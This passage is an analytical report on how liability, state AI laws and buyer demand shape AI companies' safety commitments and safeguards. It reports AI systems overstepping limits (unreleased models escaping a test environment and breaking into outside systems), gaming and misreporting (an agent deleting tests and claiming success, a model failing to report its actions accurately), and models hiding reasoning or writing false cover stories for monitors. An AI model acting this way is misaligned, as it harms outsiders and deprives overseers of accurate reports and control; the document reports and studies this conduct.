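The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the rewrite as an abandonment of earlier commitments and a question of trust. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to see the change more favorably. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and that the company kept every safeguard then in place. They value the new risk reports, due every three to six months, partly because these can cover models the company uses only internally. Their main worries are that the reports rely heavily on Anthropic's own judgment and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

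Anthropic didn't mention penalties among its reasons, and a $1 million fine seems too small to have caused such a change. But the incentive would favor a policy like the new one, whose detailed safety goals are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", so Anthropic can miss one without breaking a commitment. By April 2026, it had reported meeting two of the goals.

### One framework for the law, another for everything else

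Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two safety frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, separate from its older policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the California law and the European code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

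The best evidence for the incentive problem is that companies put their more ambitious promises in documents separate from their compliance documents. A company may hope to avoid a penalty for breaking those promises. But there are also practical reasons for a separate compliance document. The laws require material on subjects such as incident reporting that the older policies weren't organized around, and one compliance document can serve several governments.

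The separation may also give less protection than it seems. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could fit that description. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever the company makes them. A court would have to decide how broadly each provision applies.

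A legal document can also restore, at least on paper, a subject that a company had dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, apparently because it is one of the four risks in the European code.

*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that when Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would keep companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. Two months later, Anthropic publicly rewrote its own commitments. SB 53 can require a company to explain why it weakened its commitments, but it doesn't stop the company from weakening them.

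### An alleged breach of SB 53

The watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

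OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The ambiguity in OpenAI's promise gave the company a defense that clear wording would not have. The ambiguity may have been an honest drafting mistake, since few people write safety policies with prosecutors in mind. OpenAI published its separate compliance framework three months later. The accusation could have encouraged it to do so, but so could European enforcement, which was about to begin.

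### How companies kept promises without penalties

In 2023 and 2024, before the state laws, 16 companies agreed to eight voluntary, unenforceable commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognize AI-made content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into specific criteria and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

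OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites these results as an example of the partial compliance its model predicts when outsiders have weak audit rights.

The scores measure disclosure more directly than behavior. A company with excellent security would score zero if it kept the details secret, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their weights, so a repeat of the study would probably find higher scores even if nobody's security had improved. An Illinois auditor could check the security practices that a company had promised without the company having to publish the details.

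### Trading liability for disclosure

Some legislators have proposed bills that would protect developers from lawsuits if they published certain documents or obtained a certificate, which would give them a reason to do so beyond avoiding a penalty.

Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would have gone furthest by shielding developers of frontier models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The shield would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, saying this approach would reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should come with accountability.

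Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and the developer has a 50% chance of being held liable for $2 billion if it does. The expected legal cost is $1 million, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500,000 to the developer. With the shield, the safeguard has no legal value unless leaving it out would be reckless. The company's reports would protect it if it was merely careless, much as the deployer's audit file protects it however its tool performs.

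The shield might remove less deterrence than this suggests, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion already has too little financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster. But this is an argument for adding regulation or compulsory insurance, not for removing the liability that remains.

In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires similar disclosures but offers no liability shield in return. It doesn't let injured people sue over violations of the act itself, but it preserves their rights under other laws.

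The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI to serve clients. The developer would have to publish and update a description of the model and its tests, along with the instructions that shape its behavior, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. Lummis argued that professionals need this information to judge when to trust a tool, and that they should stay responsible for their advice.

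Doctors and lawyers might use the disclosures to choose better tools, but they would also bear more of the cost when a tool failed in a way the disclosures did not cover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that companies could keep their secrets by accepting liability. A developer that expected few lawsuits might well do that. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

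Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would approve private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, argued that expert bodies could update standards faster than legislators.

Certification could reward performance more than publishing a report does, because a certifier can refuse a company whose safeguards don't work. But developers would choose among certifiers, so lenient ones could win business. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lenient certifier, but might not discover the problem until after a disaster. Certifiers would have a reason to be strict from the start if they had to pay part of the damages when a model they had approved hurt someone.

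## Which frontier safety features buyers' liability reaches

Customers put pressure on developers through what they buy. A customer that wants legal cover cares only about harms it might be held liable for. It would probably pay well for a feature that stops a model from leaking the customer's client records, but almost nothing for one that stops a stranger from using the same model to build a weapon.

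The difference can be enormous. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 business customers, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses its model to cause a $50 billion disaster. A safeguard that halves this chance prevents an expected loss of

0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million a year

A single customer gains from the safeguard only if the disaster would have come through its own account (1 chance in 10,000) and a court would have held it liable (say 10%). If the customer is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that. To this customer, the safeguard is worth

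0.0005 × 0.0001 × 0.10 × $1 billion = $5 a year

Together, the 10,000 customers would pay $50,000 for a safety feature that saves society $25 million. A single customer would pay the same $50,000 for a feature that cut its chance of leaking client data from 1% to 0.5%, if a leak had a 50% chance of costing it $20 million.

The table applies this reasoning to other harms. The last column gives the predicted spending by vendors if their customers' legal exposure were their only reason to spend. A model has hidden goals if it behaves well in tests while pursuing aims its developer never intended.

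| Harm | Who would probably be liable | Would prevention lower the buyer's exposure? | Predicted investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system leaks client data | The buyer; sometimes the vendor, under its contract | Yes | High |
| A hiring or lending tool discriminates | The buyer; perhaps the vendor as its agent | Yes, where disparate impact law applies | High where enforcement is likely |
| Output infringes copyright | The buyer and the vendor | Yes, but less if the buyer has an indemnity | Moderate |
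| A chatbot misinforms a customer | The buyer | Yes, though most claims are small | Moderate |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | The buyer; perhaps the vendor | Yes, if the victim can trace it | Growing |
| A consumer chatbot encourages self-harm | The vendor | Only if the buyer runs a chatbot for the public | Low |
| A criminal gets help with a weapon | The criminal; perhaps the vendor | Hardly | Almost none |
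| A model has hidden goals | Nobody, until the model acts on them | Only if it acts while working for the buyer | Almost none |

The table would look similar if buyers wanted performance, but only for themselves and their clients. A bank may fear a leak because it would hurt clients, whether or not they sued. Low demand for weapons safeguards is therefore weak evidence of buyers' motives, but it suggests that customers won't pay for those safeguards.

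### What vendors advertise and what they test

Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions*, a sales page for large customers, has a section headed "Made to pass security review". It lists SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance, audit logs, a version suitable for health records, and controls on access and data retention, but doesn't mention weapons or hidden goals. Another Anthropic sales page, *Claude Enterprise*, comes close to defining a procurement floor when it says the product "meets the data retention, access, and audit policies that typically block adoption."

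Other vendors market to the same reviewers. On its enterprise privacy page, OpenAI promises not to train on business data by default, and offers encryption and a SOC 2 report. Google Cloud sells Model Armor, a filter that checks prompts and answers for malicious instructions and sensitive data.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, mostly deal with the bottom half of the table. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to talk it into cyberattacks, up from 59%. But the system card also reports a decline in Astra's "monitorability", or how easily a monitor can detect its misbehavior.

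Anthropic measured how often the model underlying Claude Fable 5, released in June, deceived people or cooperated with misuse. It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and signs that the model could evade oversight.

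The sales pages fit the prediction well. The system cards are a poor fit because vendors spend a lot of effort measuring harms for which their customers would rarely be liable. But the two kinds of document also have different readers. A bank's security reviewer asks about passwords and encryption, and it isn't their job to ask about biological weapons. Vendors also build most misuse safeguards into the model for everyone, so they have nothing separate to sell.

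Surveys of buyers mostly match the sales pages. *The state of AI in 2023* (McKinsey, 2023) asked companies that use AI which risks of generative AI were relevant to them. Inaccuracy came first at 56%, followed by cybersecurity at 53% and intellectual property infringement at 46%. Only 14% chose national security and 11% physical safety. In a later McKinsey survey, published in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the top three were inaccuracy, regulatory compliance and cybersecurity, each at 60 to 64%.

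A retailer that says physical safety isn't relevant to its chatbot is probably right, so the low figures don't show indifference. The high figure for inaccuracy is more informative, because wrong answers cost a company money even when nobody sues. Buyers seem to want performance when poor performance would hurt them.

### The monitoring that banks wanted changed

In a 2026 dispute over data storage, a safeguard for third parties conflicted with buyers' own legal duties. Anthropic calls its most capable tier of models Mythos-class, and Fable 5 was the first it made generally available. From June 9, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days so that its systems could search them for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the change affected only organizations with zero data retention agreements. Anthropic already kept consumers'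 conversations for safety purposes.

Anthropic wanted to store the data because a careful attacker can spread the work across several accounts. One might ask for a map of a company's network, another for a script that tries passwords, and a third for a way to delete logs. Each request could come from an honest engineer, so a system that checks requests one at a time and then discards them could miss the attack.

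Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains why many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. A bank that lets another company hold its data must notify its own customers and update contracts. Some rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so an Anthropic employee couldn't simply review a suspicious conversation. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists data retention, unpopular models and a strong competitor among the likely reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

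In September, Anthropic announced a replacement that it had designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Anthropic's enterprise customers would be able to keep prompts and responses on their own servers by November 23, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

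Buyers' liability gave them a reason to oppose the original safeguard, because storing the data added to their legal risk while most of the benefit went to other people. But they didn't ask Anthropic to abandon monitoring. The system also looks for stolen passwords and keys, which could seriously harm a bank, and the security chief of Wells Fargo said the banks had helped shape it "because our industry needs them." His statement appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, which was unlikely to include complaints.

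The new arrangement is probably weaker in two ways. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could go back to zero retention, so nobody could search their traffic for attacks spread over many sessions. And if a customer's own staff misuse the model, the warning goes to their employer. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, the evidence now passes through the deployer.

A warning creates a record, so if a company ignores one and the attack succeeds, the victim's lawyers may obtain the log and use it to show negligence. A company that fears this has a good reason to investigate its warnings, but also a reason to keep its logs for as short a time as it can.

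### Safeguards that cost vendors sales

Fable 5 also came with a safeguard that made it worse for some paying customers. Separate AI systems check each request, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers any that seem to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the safeguard would catch some harmless requests. Silicon Canals reported that within a day, users were complaining that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to the weaker model. The share of affected sessions must have been far above 5% for a biology laboratory.

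According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company has kept model switching in Fable 5.1 and 5.2. No buyer's lawyer would have asked for this feature. The system also diverts requests that look like distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model, and Anthropic does have a commercial motive for that part.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models' strongest hacking abilities only to vetted users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. They still earn some revenue this way. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, at more than twice the price of Fable 5. But a vendor that cared only about its customers' demands would sell these abilities to anyone who could pay.

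OpenAI gave up more in September, when it scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. People had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

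This is weaker evidence against the cover account than it seems, because these faults would have hurt customers too. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests and reports success. The company then ships broken software. OpenAI could therefore have canceled the model out of ordinary concern for quality. Still, customers could hardly have discovered the problem before buying, and a vendor that sold only cover might have released the model with a long list of warnings.

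Buyers' liability gives vendors no reason to be careful with models they never sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

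An incident in July supports that view. Unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its products at the time would probably have prevented this. If so, OpenAI had protected outsiders better from its customers' use of its models than from its own. There is likely an innocent reason, since developers often remove safeguards during tests to find out what a model can do. OpenAI also monitored its own use for misaligned behavior before it monitored customers' agents, and it says the version it added for those agents parallels its internal one.

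### Why vendors do more than buyers ask

The vendor may fear being sued itself. In the earlier example, suppose a court would hold the vendor liable for half of all such disasters. The safeguard would then be worth

0.0005 × 0.50 × $50 billion = $12.5 million a year

to the vendor, which is 250 times what its customers would pay for it together. Anthropic could even afford the damages, as it has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

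It is uncertain whether courts would go that far. They often excuse a company when a criminal deliberately misuses its product, unless the company could have foreseen the misuse. A system card that describes how well a model finds security flaws is good evidence that the vendor foresaw it. A vendor that publishes such a card therefore needs safeguards to show that it took care, and may want them even if it doubts that they work.

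Reputation also matters, especially for Anthropic. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that safety is central to the company's brand and that failures by its agents could damage business customers' trust. In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors. One was that the technology could develop too fast for adequate safety measures.

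The risk-factor section of Anthropic's IPO filing is itself a form of legal cover, because a company that has warned investors about a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true. The section therefore doesn't prove that the company is sincere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the section includes little about the risks to everyone else.

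Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. If he is right, the company expected investors to see safety spending as a cost rather than a selling point, which counts against the idea that the spending is all marketing.

Regulation explains some of the testing but less of vendors' decisions about which models to withhold, because the state laws let each company choose its own thresholds.

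That leaves conviction, which is hardest to observe. The employees who spoke to Mills seem to have it, and they can influence executives who don't, because a company that ignores its researchers may lose them to a competitor. The best test would be an expensive safeguard that protected only strangers and whose absence no one would notice. Outsiders rarely learn of such cases. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security, but telling a reporter also earned it some credit.

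The desire for legal cover therefore doesn't fully explain how these companies behave. It explains what they put on their sales pages, but not why they would annoy biologists or cancel a nearly finished model. It's much harder to say which of the other motives matters most, because they would all lead a company to act the same way if it expects the public to find out about a disaster.

### Teenagers and chatbots

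Public chatbots test the vendor's own liability more cleanly, because no deployer stands between the vendor and the person harmed. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company announced new safety measures at about the same time. Two Texas families sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

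In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and treated the app as a product whose design could be defective. That October, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company agreed to settle with several families in January 2026.

OpenAI also added safety features after being sued. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. About five weeks later, OpenAI launched parental controls. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and OpenAI may alert them if the child seems to be in acute distress.

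The timing strongly suggests that lawsuits sped up these features, but it doesn't show that they were the only cause. The press covered the deaths widely, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025. OpenAI may also have started work on some of the controls before the Raine family sued.

Evidence on whether the protections work is mixed. Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post got around OpenAI's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. One alert he tested took about a day to arrive. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab reported that the leading chatbots had improved at answering explicit statements about suicide but still missed less obvious warning signs, particularly in long conversations.

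OpenAI's own tests are more encouraging. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose the test conversations and decided what counted as acceptable. It estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to at least 1.2 million people, so even a modest improvement could matter a great deal. Nobody has published good evidence on whether fewer teenagers have come to harm.

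The Raine case also shows how a safeguard can provide legal cover without having prevented the harm. In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages may help OpenAI's defense whether or not they helped him. Parental controls could support a similar defense if a court decides that parents should have switched them on. Character.AI's ban is harder to use as a defense because it works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

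### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

Agents could change the table more than any new safety law, because they can injure strangers while working for an identifiable customer. In 2026, both OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 and had disclosed a fourth by September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models were taking cybersecurity tests and that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

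The developers were running these models themselves, so the victims knew whom to blame. If a customer's agent did the same thing, the victim could often trace the break-in to the customer's account, and the vendor's contract would probably make the customer responsible for what its agent did. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously.

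The victim could still have trouble winning. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but US courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial. A hospital whose equipment stopped working might have a stronger claim than a company that had to pay for a week of repairs.

Suppose a company's agents have a 0.5% chance each year of breaking into an outside system. There is an 80% chance that the victim traces the break-in, then a 50% chance that the company is liable, for $5 million. Its expected cost is

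0.005 × 0.80 × 0.50 × $5 million = $10,000

A monitor that stops nine in ten break-ins is worth $9,000 to this company, and it would be worth about $90,000 if the company used ten times as many agents. The company could instead buy records showing that it set limits and that an employee approved the agent's permissions. If the records cut the chance of liability to 10%, they would be worth $8,000. The monitor would then be worth only $1,800, much as the audit file made the repair worth less.

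If companies pay for monitors, other people could benefit. A monitor that stops an agent from entering a system without permission might also catch a model pursuing hidden goals. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Liability for agents could make customers willing to share that cost. Such liability would do little about weapons or the vendor's own experiments.

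Buyers' liability would also do little about a model that can deceive its monitor. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people checking it. If a customer's agent did this and then harmed someone, the log might contain nothing suspicious, and the customer could offer that log to a court as evidence of care.
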